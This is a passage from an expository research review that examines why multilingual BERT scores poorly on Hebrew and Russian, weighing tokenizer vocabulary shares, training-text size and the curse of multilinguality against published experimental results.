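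A defender of the explanation can reply that about fourteen of mBERT's languages share the Cyrillic pieces. An equal division would leave each language fewer than 1,000, well below Hebrew's 2,482. But Russian can use more than an equal share. It has by far the largest Wikipedia of the fourteen, so it influenced the choice of pieces most, and it can also use many pieces included because of Ukrainian or Bulgarian. The number it can use lies somewhere between 1,000 and 13,782. mBERT's vocabulary also covered twice as large a share of the Russian test verbs in CLAMS as of the Hebrew ones. Russian therefore probably has more usable pieces than Hebrew, so the reply weakens the objection but does not refute it.

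The equal scores also depend on the scoring method. Under Taktasheva and colleagues' whole-sentence scoring, Russian scored well above Hebrew, as the claims about pieces and sharing predict. But English fell to Hebrew's level, which no version of the script explanation predicts.

### The claim in policy writing

By 2023 the explanation had appeared in advice for governments and companies. Nicholas and Bhatia were writing about content moderation, for which Meta, for example, was using a multilingual model to detect harmful posts in over 100 languages. They wrote that multilingual models learn mostly from English, so their vocabularies skew towards English. They suggested that a model might have an entry for "riposte" but none for the Spanish "escritorio" ("desk"), the common Hebrew fragment "tzv" or a particular letter of Tigrinya. They concluded that such gaps lower performance on many tasks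 and make moderation systems easier to fool with typos or altered spacing.

These examples are hypothetical, and the Spanish one has nothing to do with script. In it, a common word in a large Latin-script language loses its place to a rarer English word. The same part of the report says that multilingual models perform poorly on non-Latin scripts, on languages that have no relatives, and on language families in which no member has plenty of text. It also says that adding languages makes a model worse at each. These claims may all be true, but a policymaker could not tell from them whether to ask for more word pieces, more text or fewer languages per model. The report's main recommendations do not depend on the answer. They are that companies disclose the languages in which they use these models and that funders support research communities working on particular languages.

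### Unequal token counts in later models

Petrov and colleagues turned the complaint about vocabularies into something measurable. They took 2,000 sentences that human translators had put into 200 languages and counted the tokens (the later name for word pieces) that various models needed for each. The *premium* of language A over language B is the ratio

$$\frac{|t(s_A)|}{|t(s_B)|}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are translations of the same sentence and $|t(s)|$ is the number of tokens in $s$. The table gives premiums over English. The last row counts characters, to show how long the text itself is in each language.

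| Tokenizer | French | German | Russian | Hebrew | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2.00 | 2.14 | 5.74 | 4.39 | 3.89 |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 (2023) | 1.60 | 1.58 | 2.49 | 3.66 | 2.96 |
| XLM-R, Meta's model for 100 languages | 1.30 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 2.27 |
| Characters | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

GPT-2's tokenizer split the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why" into six tokens because it builds tokens from bytes, and a Cyrillic letter takes two bytes. mBERT's vocabulary contains whole characters, so the model never needs more than one piece per letter.

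The Hebrew column shows that much of the premium comes from the tokenizer. The Hebrew text has 22% fewer characters than the English original, yet GPT-4's tokenizer used 3.66 times as many tokens for it. XLM-R also has a single vocabulary for all its languages, but it used only 12% more tokens for Hebrew than for English, and fewer for Hebrew and Russian than for French. Its developers sampled rare languages more heavily when they built the vocabulary. So a shared vocabulary does not have to disadvantage these scripts. A language written in Latin script can also have a high premium, as Yoruba does in XLM-R, at 2.27.

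Petrov and colleagues also estimated that English text would need only 10% more tokens with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, and 30% more with a tenth. The increase is small because the last entries in a large vocabulary are rare words. The same relationship suggests that a language with only 2,500 entries would save many tokens with each additional entry.

They measured length, processing time and price, but left open whether long token sequences also make a model less accurate. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, tested OpenAI's paid service in 22 languages and found that speakers of many of them paid more and got poorer results. A shortage of training text could explain both the higher prices and the poorer results, so the study does not show that the token counts caused the poor results.

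### What researchers have measured since 2025

Training a separate tokenizer for each language tests whether unequal division of a shared vocabulary causes the premiums. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 such tokenizers for 97 languages, including Hebrew and Russian. Every language had 300 megabytes of text and the same range of vocabulary sizes. Token counts for the same sentences still varied widely between languages, and they were no more equal with the largest vocabularies than with the smallest. Part of the variation came from spaces, because most tokenizers cannot merge across a space and languages differ in how many separate words they use to say the same thing. Giving each language a vocabulary size chosen for it reduced the variance between languages to about a seventh of its previous level. Equal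 shares of mBERT's vocabulary would therefore not have equalized token counts across its languages.

Hebrew and Russian themselves do not seem especially hard to tokenize. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (Land and Arnett, 2025) measured tokens per character when each language had its own tokenizer. Russian and English both needed 0.21, and Hebrew needed 0.24. Since Hebrew uses about 0.78 characters for every English one, a dedicated Hebrew tokenizer should need roughly 10% fewer tokens than an English one for the same content. This estimate is approximate because it combines figures from two different collections of text, but it is so far below 3.66 that most of Hebrew's premium in GPT-4 must come from how the vocabulary was divided.

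Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap, and several comparisons attribute this more to how vocabulary entries are allocated among languages than to vocabulary size. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found that recent tokenizers pack 2.6 to 3.8 times as much Russian text into each token as GPT-2 did, compared with less than 1.1 times as much English text. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,000 entries and gpt-oss's has 200,000, but their average efficiency across languages was almost the same. For African languages, *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports an average premium of 2.43 for Gemma 4 and 3.09 for Aya Expanse, although their vocabularies are about the same size.

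Tokenizer designers have begun to choose deliberately how to divide the vocabulary among scripts. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a recipe that fixes the number of entries for each script before training the tokenizer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's that needs fewer tokens for English and for 161 of 204 languages. It does this partly by allowing tokens that span several words, so the gains in other languages did not require using more tokens for English.

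Most of these studies did not test whether any of this improves the models. Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, and cite English experiments in which better compression did not improve performance. They suspect that languages with high premiums have more to gain. *SEA-BED* (2025), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, gave mixed results. Across 13 models, Filipino had the largest share of the vocabulary but scored below Indonesian, and languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Thai and Lao, showed no consistent pattern. Tetum, which uses the Latin script, had no tokens of its own and scored worst. The strongest recent support comes from *MoTo* (2026), in which a separate vocabulary for each language raised accuracy most in Farsi, Chinese and Japanese, and in Turkish and Vietnamese, which use Latin letters but have small shares of the training text.

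## The rival case for too little text or too many languages

Two other explanations for mBERT's weak results don't involve script. mBERT may have seen too little text in some languages to learn them well, or 104 languages may be too many for a network of BERT's size, leaving each with less capacity than it would have in its own model. If too little text is the problem, scores should rise with the size of a language's Wikipedia, whatever its script. If too many languages are the problem, a model trained on one language should beat mBERT even when both use the same Wikipedia text for that language.

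### Wikipedia size and mBERT's scores

The fullest case for too little text comes from Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* They measured the amount of text in each language by its WikiSize, the base-2 logarithm of the size in megabytes of its compressed file of Wikipedia articles. Each step up the scale means twice as much text. English has a WikiSize of 14, and Yoruba has the smallest, 3.

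They then fine-tuned mBERT on labelled examples in each language for three tasks. Named entity recognition, which covered 99 languages, involves finding the names of people, places and organisations. The other two tasks, which covered 54 languages, were labelling each word's part of speech and parsing, which identifies the word that each other word in the sentence depends on. They compared mBERT with the best earlier systems, which did not use BERT. The table gives mean F1 scores for named entity recognition. F1 penalises both missed names and false ones.

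| WikiSize | File size | Languages | Not in Latin script | Examples | Earlier system | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–11 MB | 4 | 0 | Yoruba, Sicilian | 93 | 82 |
| 4 | 11–22 MB | 6 | 1 | Malagasy, Chuvash | 92 | 81 |
| 5 | 22–44 MB | 19 | 9 | Icelandic, Mongolian | 83 | 77 |
| 6 | 44–88 MB | 12 | 4 | Afrikaans, Tatar | 88 | 86 |
| 7 | 88–177 MB | 15 | 9 | Latvian, Hindi | 87 | 91 |
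| 8 | 177–354 MB | 15 | 5 | Danish, Greek | 85 | 91 |
| 9 | 354–707 MB | 10 | 4 | Hebrew, Finnish, Korean | 91 | 92 |
| 10 | 0.7–1.4 GB | 7 | 2 | Dutch, Arabic | 92 | 93 |
| 11 | 1.4–2.8 GB | 6 | 2 | Italian, Japanese | 89 | 84 |
| 12 | 2.8–5.7 GB | 4 | 1 | Russian, German, French, Spanish | 92 | 91 |
| 14 | 11–23 GB | 1 | 0 | English | 92 | 85 |

For most languages above WikiSize 6, mBERT did about as well as the earlier systems or better. Below 6 it did worse, by more than ten points in the smallest group. The 29 languages below 6 are the bottom 30% of the list, and Wu and Dredze warned against relying on mBERT alone for them. Google had sampled small Wikipedias more heavily than their size warranted, but this evidently did not close the gap.

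The size of the Wikipedia is not the only thing that changes down the table. The labelled data for this task came from an automatic process run on Wikipedia itself, so languages with little pretraining text also had few labelled examples, sometimes only 100 sentences. Wu and Dredze fitted straight lines to separate the two. Taken alone, a doubling of Wikipedia size went with a gain of 1.5 points. With the amount of labelled data in the same equation, the sign flipped:

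$$\text{F1} \approx a + 0.029 \,\log_2(\text{labelled examples}) - 0.014 \times \text{WikiSize}$$

Here F1 runs from 0 to 1 and $a$ is a constant. The regression predicts that, between two languages with equal labelled data, the one with twice as much Wikipedia text will score 1.4 points lower. Extra text probably does no harm, and a straight line is more likely a poor fit, since mBERT also loses ground at the top of the table, especially in English. But the regression makes the drop below WikiSize 6 weaker evidence for a shortage of pretraining text than it looks, and Wu and Dredze said that such a correlation could not establish the cause.

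They published a score for every language but did not split the scores by script. The next table splits them for the five groups that have at least four languages on each side, counting Serbian as Cyrillic.

| WikiSize | Latin script: earlier system | Latin script: mBERT | Other scripts: earlier system | Other scripts: mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87 | 85 | 79 | 69 |
| 6 | 91 | 90 | 81 | 77 |
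| 7 | 86 | 93 | 87 | 90 |
| 8 | 89 | 92 | 76 | 89 |
| 9 | 92 | 93 | 90 | 91 |

At every WikiSize, mBERT scored lower in non-Latin scripts than in Latin script. The gap is about three points from WikiSize 7 up but sixteen at WikiSize 5, where mBERT trailed the earlier system by ten points in non-Latin scripts and by only two in Latin script. This roughly fits the idea that a small language in Latin script can benefit from larger languages in the same script, while one in Gujarati or Burmese script cannot. However, the groups are small and their languages differ in how much labelled data they have, so the sixteen points are surely not all due to script. Hebrew, at WikiSize 9, is in the range where the gap is small.

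### Small languages with a model of their own

Wu and Dredze also asked whether small languages did badly because they had to share mBERT with large ones. They trained separate BERT models on the Wikipedias of four small languages, each with its own vocabulary. Since nobody knew the best settings for so little text, they tried four: a standard 12-layer model with 30,000 word pieces, one with six layers, one with 10,000 word pieces, and one that read shorter passages in larger batches. The table gives the best result of the four.

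| | Latvian | Afrikaans | Mongolian | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSize | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Wikipedia text, in millions of tokens | 21.8 | 28.8 | 6.4 | 0.9 |
| Names: mBERT | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.7 | 80.5 |
| Names: best one-language BERT | 93.4 | 91.8 | 58.9 | 80.2 |
| Parsing: mBERT | 77.8 | 83.2 | none | none |
| Parsing: best one-language BERT | 74.2 | 80.8 | none | none |

mBERT won every comparison in the table. The one-language models came out ahead only in labelling Latvian parts of speech, by less than a tenth of a point. Mongolian is the most interesting case here, because it is written in Cyrillic. Its own model had a dedicated vocabulary and no other languages to compete with, and still did six points worse than mBERT. On this evidence, neither the shared vocabulary nor the crowd of other languages was Mongolian's main problem.

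A model trained on a small language together with a larger related language scored in between. Adding Dutch raised the Afrikaans parsing score from 80.8 to 81.7, and adding Lithuanian raised Latvian from 74.2 to 74.4. Wu and Dredze concluded that small languages benefit from being trained with others, and that they need more text or a training method that makes better use of the existing text. They pointed to web text as a remedy. Mongolian has 6 million tokens in Wikipedia and 248 million in the web collection Meta assembled for XLM-R.

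Each new model trained for only about 20 hours on a single graphics card, which is a weakness of the experiment. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap. The Mongolian and Yoruba models had already begun to memorise their training text.

### Where Hebrew and Russian fall

These four languages are not much like Hebrew or Russian, which have far more text. Russian is in the same group, WikiSize 12, as German, French and Spanish. German and French both averaged well above Russian on CLAMS, so a shortage of text cannot explain the Russian score unless Russian needs much more text than German does to reach the same level.

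Hebrew is three steps lower, so its Wikipedia is about an eighth the size of the Russian one. The difference is smaller in tokens. In *WikiBERT Models*, Pyysalo, Kanerva and colleagues counted 166 million for Hebrew, 565 million for Russian (3.4 times as many), 858 million for French and 1 billion for German. Hebrew had much less text than Russian by either measure, yet the two had the same average on CLAMS. Russian did score well above Hebrew in the later rerun that scored whole sentences, which fits the sizes better. But English, which has the most text, was level with Hebrew in that rerun.

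Wu and Dredze's results for the two languages look quite different from those in the CLAMS table. For parsing, the unlabelled score counts the words that the model attached to the right word, and the labelled score also requires the right relation, such as subject or object.

| Task | Hebrew: earlier system | Hebrew: mBERT | Russian: earlier system | Russian: mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 79.0 | 87.4 | 90.1 | 89.4 |
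| Parts of speech | 97.5 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Parsing, unlabelled | 82.5 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
| Parsing, labelled | 78.7 | 85.2 | 92.9 | 87.9 |

In Hebrew, mBERT beat the earlier systems by a wide margin on two of the three tasks. In Russian, it was level with them on everything except labelled parsing, where it was five points behind. The Russian parsing scores are for SynTagRus, the larger of two annotated collections.

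mBERT's labelled scores were low in most languages, so the five-point loss in Russian may not reflect the weakness that CLAMS found there. Wu and Dredze attribute the low scores to their parser having no information about parts of speech, which the earlier system had learned alongside parsing. The losses also did not divide by script. Polish and Finnish, both in Latin script, lost between 7.3 and 12.5 points, more than Russian, while French lost less than two and Ukrainian, in Cyrillic, lost 4.7.

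These results come after fine-tuning, which CLAMS does not involve. Thousands of labelled sentences can teach a model things about Hebrew that it did not learn in pretraining, so mBERT could score well on parsing and still score poorly on agreement. The parsing scores do rule out the stronger claim that mBERT's representations of Hebrew were too poor to be useful.

### Hebrew question answering

A more surprising result for Hebrew comes from Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025), who built *HeQ*, a set of 30,147 questions about passages from Hebrew Wikipedia and the Israeli technology news site Geektime. The model has to mark the part of the passage that answers the question. They fine-tuned mBERT and two Hebrew-only models, AlephBERT and AlephBERTGimel, on the same examples. AlephBERT was the usual starting point for Hebrew work at the time, and AlephBERTGimel is a variant with a larger vocabulary,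 which splits fewer words.

| Model | Exact match | Word overlap (F1) | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 62.7 | 71.4 | 78.2 |
| AlephBERT | 57.9 | 67.7 | 76.1 |
| AlephBERTGimel | 57.1 | 67.4 | 75.3 |

The last column shows scores on a measure that Cohen and colleagues designed for languages like Hebrew, in which "in the house" is a single word. Under ordinary scoring, a model that answers "house" when the correct answer is "in the house" gets no credit. The new measure compares words letter by letter and gives that answer most of the credit.

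mBERT won on all three measures, although it had seen the least Hebrew text of the three models and had the fewest Hebrew word pieces. It also won on ParaShoot, an older and smaller Hebrew set, with 32.1% exact matches against 26.0% and 24.7% when all three learned from ParaShoot's own examples. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to mBERT having seen the most text overall, counting all its languages, and suggested that future Hebrew models should train on English as well. They did not test that explanation, and the models differ in other ways. But the result is hard to square with the view that sharing a model with 103 other languages is simply bad for Hebrew, or that a short supply of Hebrew word pieces does general damage.

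This comparison bears less directly on verb agreement, because Cohen and colleagues found that scores on word structure and grammar tasks poorly predicted scores on reading comprehension. AlephBERTGimel's larger vocabulary helped with the grammatical tasks in earlier work but made no significant difference in their reading comprehension tests. The experiments date from around 2023, so the ranking describes the Hebrew models of that time.

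### The curse of multilinguality

The idea that a model can have too many languages is usually called the curse of multilinguality, a name from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R. A network has a fixed number of parameters, so each added language leaves less room for the others. But a language with little text can also benefit from what the network learns from related languages. As languages are added, this benefit outweighs the crowding at first, but later the crowding outweighs the benefit.

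They measured this on XNLI, a test in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of pretraining languages from 7 to 15, mostly in the languages with little text. With more than 15, it fell in every language. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

If lack of room is the cause, a bigger network should help, and it did. Conneau and colleagues widened the representation of each position from 768 numbers, which is mBERT's width, to 960 for the 30-language model and 1,152 for the 100-language model. The 30-language model then caught up with the 7-language one. The 100-language model did not, which they attributed to its vocabulary, fixed at 150,000 pieces for every model. In separate runs with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000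 to 256,000 pieces while narrowing the rest of the network to keep the total number of parameters the same, and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Conneau and colleagues, who named the curse of multilinguality, therefore thought it was partly a shortage of word pieces, so the two explanations are less separate than they first seem.

Conneau and colleagues also compared a seven-language model with seven one-language BERT models, all trained on Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the multilingual model for XNLI either on English examples alone or on examples in all seven languages, most of which were machine-translated.

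| XNLI accuracy (%) | English | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-language BERT | 84.5 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| Seven languages, English examples | 82.3 | 76.8 | 74.7 | 72.5 | 73.1 | 60.8 | 62.3 |
| Seven languages, examples in all seven | 84.6 | 80.1 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 78.0 | 68.7 | 66.7 |

In the first two rows, the shared model trails by 5.3 points in German and 3.0 in Russian, but this is not a fair measure of the effect of sharing, because a Russian-only model must have learned the task from Russian examples while the shared model saw only English ones. With examples in every language, the shared model matched the Russian one, though that comparison favors the shared model, which had seven times as many examples. Taken together, the rows suggest that sharing with six other languages did Russian little harm,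 but they don't show how sharing with 103 others would affect it.

The same experiment is also evidence that the amount of text matters. When Conneau and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with web text, the single-language models improved by 10.7 points in Swahili, 7.8 in Urdu and 2.7 in Russian. They found that a BERT model needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn much. The Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias are smaller than that, but the Hebrew and Russian ones are large enough.

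### The same Wikipedia, one language at a time

To isolate the effect of crowding, one could compare mBERT with a model trained on exactly the same text for one language and no other languages. Pyysalo and colleagues came close to this with WikiBERT, a set of 42 BERT models, each trained on the Wikipedia of a single language with its own vocabulary. They compared these models with mBERT on a cloze test and on parsing. For the cloze test, they hid 15% of the words in a sentence, including every piece of any split word, and counted how many pieces each model restored correctly. For parsing, they fine-tuned each model.

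| Language | Wikipedia tokens | Cloze: mBERT | Cloze: WikiBERT | Labelled parsing: mBERT | Labelled parsing: WikiBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.7 billion | 37.4 | 46.6 | 88.09 | 88.05 |
| German | 1.0 billion | 33.9 | 46.9 | 83.16 | 84.13 |
| French | 858 million | 41.3 | 52.1 | 89.22 | 88.77 |
| Russian | 565 million | 27.2 | 46.9 | 90.35 | 91.13 |
| Hebrew | 166 million | 21.0 | 21.8 | 88.77 | 90.17 |
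| Finnish | 97 million | 12.9 | 27.7 | 87.64 | 90.81 |
| Greek | 81 million | 21.4 | 45.4 | 91.63 | 92.35 |
| Belarusian | 34 million | 18.2 | 36.4 | 81.77 | 79.81 |

On the cloze test, the Russian model beat mBERT by 20 points. The Hebrew model beat it by less than one, the smallest gain in any language except Japanese, where mBERT won. Pyysalo and colleagues cautioned that the test favours one-language models, because they choose only among word pieces of the right language. The models also have different vocabularies, so they are not predicting the same pieces. For both reasons, the cloze scores deserve little weight.

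The parsing scores are more reliable, since repeated runs usually differed by less than 0.1 points. WikiBERT averaged 86.6 against mBERT's 86.1. It gained 1.4 points in Hebrew, removing about an eighth of mBERT's errors, and 0.8 in Russian, slightly less than in German. The largest gain was in Finnish, which has a fairly large Wikipedia and few large related languages. Belarusian lost most, presumably because its own Wikipedia is small and it benefits in mBERT from Russian, a very large related language. Pyysalo and colleagues saw signs that a separate model helps most with between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, a range that includes Hebrew and Russian, though they called the data very noisy.

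Both models were trained only on Wikipedia, so WikiBERT's advantage in Hebrew and Russian cannot come from more text. It could come from a vocabulary dedicated to one language, from a network dedicated to one language, or from the many more passes over the same text that single-language training allows. The total advantage is around one point in parsing. That is small next to the gap of 20 points or more between Hebrew and German on CLAMS, but training a parser on labelled data may hide much of the weakness that CLAMS exposes.

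### Studies at larger scale

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) later varied the languages deliberately. For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, they trained about 8,400 small multilingual models and 1,900 one-language models, covering 252 languages. Some researchers had suspected that the curse came from poor word splitting in multilingual models. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues gave each language under test its own vocabulary of up to 32,000 pieces and kept it unchanged when they added text from ten other languages.

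They measured the results as equivalent amounts of text. For a language with 1 million tokens, the added text helped as much as up to a third more text of its own. For a language with 1 billion tokens, it hurt as much as losing 63% of its text in their largest model and 88% in their smallest. It also hurt languages with 100 million tokens. Hebrew and Russian have between 100 million and 1 billion tokens, so on this evidence both should do somewhat worse in a shared model, even with a perfect vocabulary. However, the largest model had only 45 million parameters, and the losses shrank as models grew.

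How fast they shrink is one of the questions in Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, a study of 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Take a model with $N$ parameters that learns $K$ languages from $T$ tokens of each. With their estimates filled in, the equation they fitted for its prediction error comes to

$$\text{error} = e_0 + a\,K^{0.11}\,N^{-\alpha} + b\,K^{-0.04}\,T^{-\beta}$$

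where the remaining letters are constants. The first term is the error that no amount of training removes. The second is the part due to limited size and the third the part due to limited text. The exponent 0.11 is positive, so more languages need a bigger network. The exponent −0.04 is slightly negative, so each language needs a little less text of its own when it has company. Longpre and colleagues called the curse mild, and found that a larger model eases it more than extra text does.

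In their example, a developer who wants four times as many languages without any loss needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Extending the same rule to 104 languages gives a model about three times the size of a one-language model. This is a rough guide, because they tested no more than 50 languages in this part of the study and sampled them equally. But mBERT has the same layers as English BERT, and nearly all of its extra parameters are in the vocabulary table, so by this rule it was too small to handle 104 languages without loss.

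Crowding affects all of mBERT's languages, so it could explain why English did well on CLAMS and Russian badly only if it hurt some languages more than others. Some evidence suggests that it does, and that script is part of the reason. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and scored how much each helped or hindered the other, with negative scores for hindrance. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Script mattered more than language family. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small BERT-like models on every pair of 83 languages and also found that interference followed script more closely than family.

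Hebrew does not fit easily with a simple version of this. In the ATLAS pairs, it was among the five most helpful partners for 11 of 30 languages, behind only English, French and Spanish, although no other language in the set of large Wikipedias uses its script. Longpre and colleagues also found that help in one direction did not predict help in the other, so Hebrew may help other languages more than they help it.

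The small one-language Goldfish models are the best recent test of how much the amount of text matters on its own. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained them for 350 languages on at most 1 gigabyte of text each. They adjusted that limit for scripts that need more bytes to express the same content, so the largest models saw the equivalent of about 200 million English tokens, close to the size of the Hebrew Wikipedia. On MultiBLiMP, the agreement test in 101 languages, Goldfish averaged 78.8% over the 74 languages that both MultiBLiMP and Goldfish cover. The 1-billion-parameter versions of the multilingual Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, eight times the size of the Goldfish models, averaged 78.0% and 77.4%. All of these models were close to guessing on three tests of reasoning and reading.

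Chang and colleagues suggested that reasoning may transfer between languages better than grammar does. That would fit the Hebrew results, in which a Hebrew-only model parsed better than mBERT, but mBERT answered questions better than Hebrew-only models. It would also mean that a language needs its own text most for skills like grammatical agreement. In line with this, Jumelet and colleagues found that accuracy among the 42 models they tested on MultiBLiMP depended mainly on model size and the language's frequency in the training data.

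Yet Goldfish's Hebrew model scored nearly nine points lower than its Russian model on MultiBLiMP, even though both languages have enough web text to reach the one-gigabyte limit. Neither a smaller supply of text nor the presence of other languages can explain that gap.

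## Whether sharing word pieces between languages helps or harms

The script explanation also assumes that languages benefit from sharing word pieces, and that Hebrew does not get this benefit because no other language in the model uses its script. Researchers have tested this many times, but most of the tests measure transfer between languages, while the Hebrew and Russian results concern quality within one language.

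Transfer means learning a task in one language and doing it in another, as when a researcher fine-tunes a model on English examples and tests it on Russian ones without giving it any Russian labels. Quality within one language is how well the model handles that language itself, for instance how well it predicts Russian text or picks the right Russian verb form. CLAMS measures quality, since it involves no fine-tuning and no second language. A model that had learned English and Hebrew separately could in principle know Hebrew grammar very well and still transfer nothing from English to Hebrew.

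### Transfer between scripts in mBERT

In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Telmo Pires and two colleagues at Google fine-tuned mBERT to find names in one language and tested it in another, for every pair of 16 languages. For each pair they compared the word pieces that occur in names in the training data, $E_{\text{train}}$, with those in the test data, $E_{\text{eval}}$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|E_{\text{train}} \cap E_{\text{eval}}|}{|E_{\text{train}} \cup E_{\text{eval}}|}$$

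English BERT, run for comparison, transferred between languages only to the extent that their names shared word pieces, and its F1 was near zero across scripts. mBERT's F1 barely depended on this overlap and was between 40 and 70 even for language pairs with almost none.

Pires and colleagues also tested part-of-speech tagging. After fine-tuning on Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, mBERT tagged 91.1% of Hindi words correctly without having seen one labelled word in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Fine-tuning on Hindi itself gave 97.1%. But Urdu and Hindi have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary, so this is close to the easiest change of script possible. After fine-tuning on English, mBERT reached 87.1% in Bulgarian, which uses Cyrillic, but only 49.4% in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suspected that word order was the cause, since Japanese puts the verb last while English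 and Bulgarian put it between subject and object.

Languages in different scripts still share some word pieces, because numbers, web addresses and Latin-script names appear in every Wikipedia. Pires and colleagues guessed that these pieces act as anchors. mBERT has one representation for "2018" in all its languages, which might pull the words around it in each language towards a common space. The researchers could not test this idea on mBERT because it had been trained with the shared pieces from the start.

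### Taking the shared pieces away

Three groups then trained small BERT-like models from scratch on English and one other language, with and without pieces in common.

- K, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, shifted the code number of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The result, "Fake-English", has the grammar and word frequencies of English but no character in common with any other language.
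- Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, built a separate vocabulary for each language and then either merged identical strings or added a language prefix so that nothing matched.
- Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, compared one joint vocabulary of 32,000 pieces with two separate ones of 32,000 each.

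All three fine-tuned on English (or Fake-English) examples from XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and then tested in the other language.

| XNLI accuracy (%) | Language tested | Pieces shared | No pieces shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| | Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |
| | Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Wu and colleagues | French | 74.0 | 72.1 |
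| | Russian | 68.1 | 67.5 |
| | Chinese | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| Artetxe and colleagues | Russian | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| | Greek | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| | Arabic | 68.5 | 71.3 |
| | Urdu | 60.6 | 58.0 |

Removing every shared piece lowered accuracy by about a point in the first two experiments, so transfer does not require them. K and colleagues also trained a model on English and Fake-English together. After fine-tuning on Fake-English, it scored 78.0% in Fake-English and 77.5% in English, so changing only the characters lowered accuracy by half a point. Scrambling the word order during pretraining lowered accuracy far more, from 65.7% to 53.6% in Russian, and making the network shallow did too. With about the same number of parameters, a one-layer model scored 45.0% in Russian and a 24-layer model scored 67.6%. Wu and colleagues found that the languages need to share upper layers. When each language had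 its own bottom six of the eight layers, accuracy fell to 43.6% in Russian and 37.4% in Chinese, not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

The gains in the last group of rows are harder to interpret, because two separate vocabularies of 32,000 also give the pair twice as many entries. Artetxe and colleagues thought the number of pieces each language can use matters more than whether it shares them, because languages compete for places in a joint vocabulary. They supported this with four 15-language models that differed in vocabulary size. Average accuracy rose from 65.0% with 32,000 pieces to 67.1% with 64,000, 69.0% with 100,000 and 70.5% with 200,000.

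Moving from the smallest vocabulary to the largest raised scores by an average of 5.6 points for the seven Latin-script languages and 5.4 for the eight in other scripts, so the gain was not related to script. Greek, the only language in its script, gained 7.3, but Swahili and Turkish, both in Latin script, gained 10.5 and 8.9. Each model was trained only once, so a difference of a point or two in any single language may be noise.

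### How languages line up without anchors

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality*, looked for what, other than shared words, brings languages together in BERT. They trained tiny BERT models, which represented each position with 64 numbers instead of 768, on an easy-to-read English Bible and a copy of it in which the word pieces had different ID numbers. The models still matched English sentences to their copies 97% of the time.

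They then removed three other things the two versions shared. BERT normally uses the same special symbols, such as the mask, and the same numbers for encoding a word's position in every language. The random pieces that sometimes replace hidden ones during training may also come from the other language. Giving each language its own position numbers lowered sentence matching to 61%, while removing either of the other two did limited damage. Removing all three lowered it to 23%, and to zero in a much larger model. Dufter and Schütze concluded that a small network aligns languages because it has no room to store each one separately.

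In almost all of these experiments, the models predicted the text about equally well. Reversing the word order of the copy also destroyed the alignment but didn't change how well the models predicted the text. A model can therefore handle two languages equally well even when they are completely disconnected inside it, so transfer experiments reveal little about the Hebrew and Russian scores.

### The opposite result in left-to-right models

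A later and more careful experiment found that shared pieces matter a great deal. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained 24 models, four for each of six languages paired with English. Each model had 85 million parameters outside the vocabulary table. The models predict the next piece from the ones before it, as GPT-2 and most current chatbots do. All four models for a language pair saw the same text cut into the same pieces, and only the numbering differed. A piece that was not to be shared got a new number whenever it occurred in the second language. This rules out the differences in vocabulary quality that make the older comparisons hard to interpret.

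They also tested whether the meaning of shared pieces matters. They ranked the pieces common to both languages by how similarly the two languages use them, then trained one model that shared only the more similar half and another that shared only the less similar half. The table gives XNLI accuracy in the second language after fine-tuning on English.

| Paired with English | All common pieces shared | Similar meanings only | Different meanings only | None shared |
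|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 |
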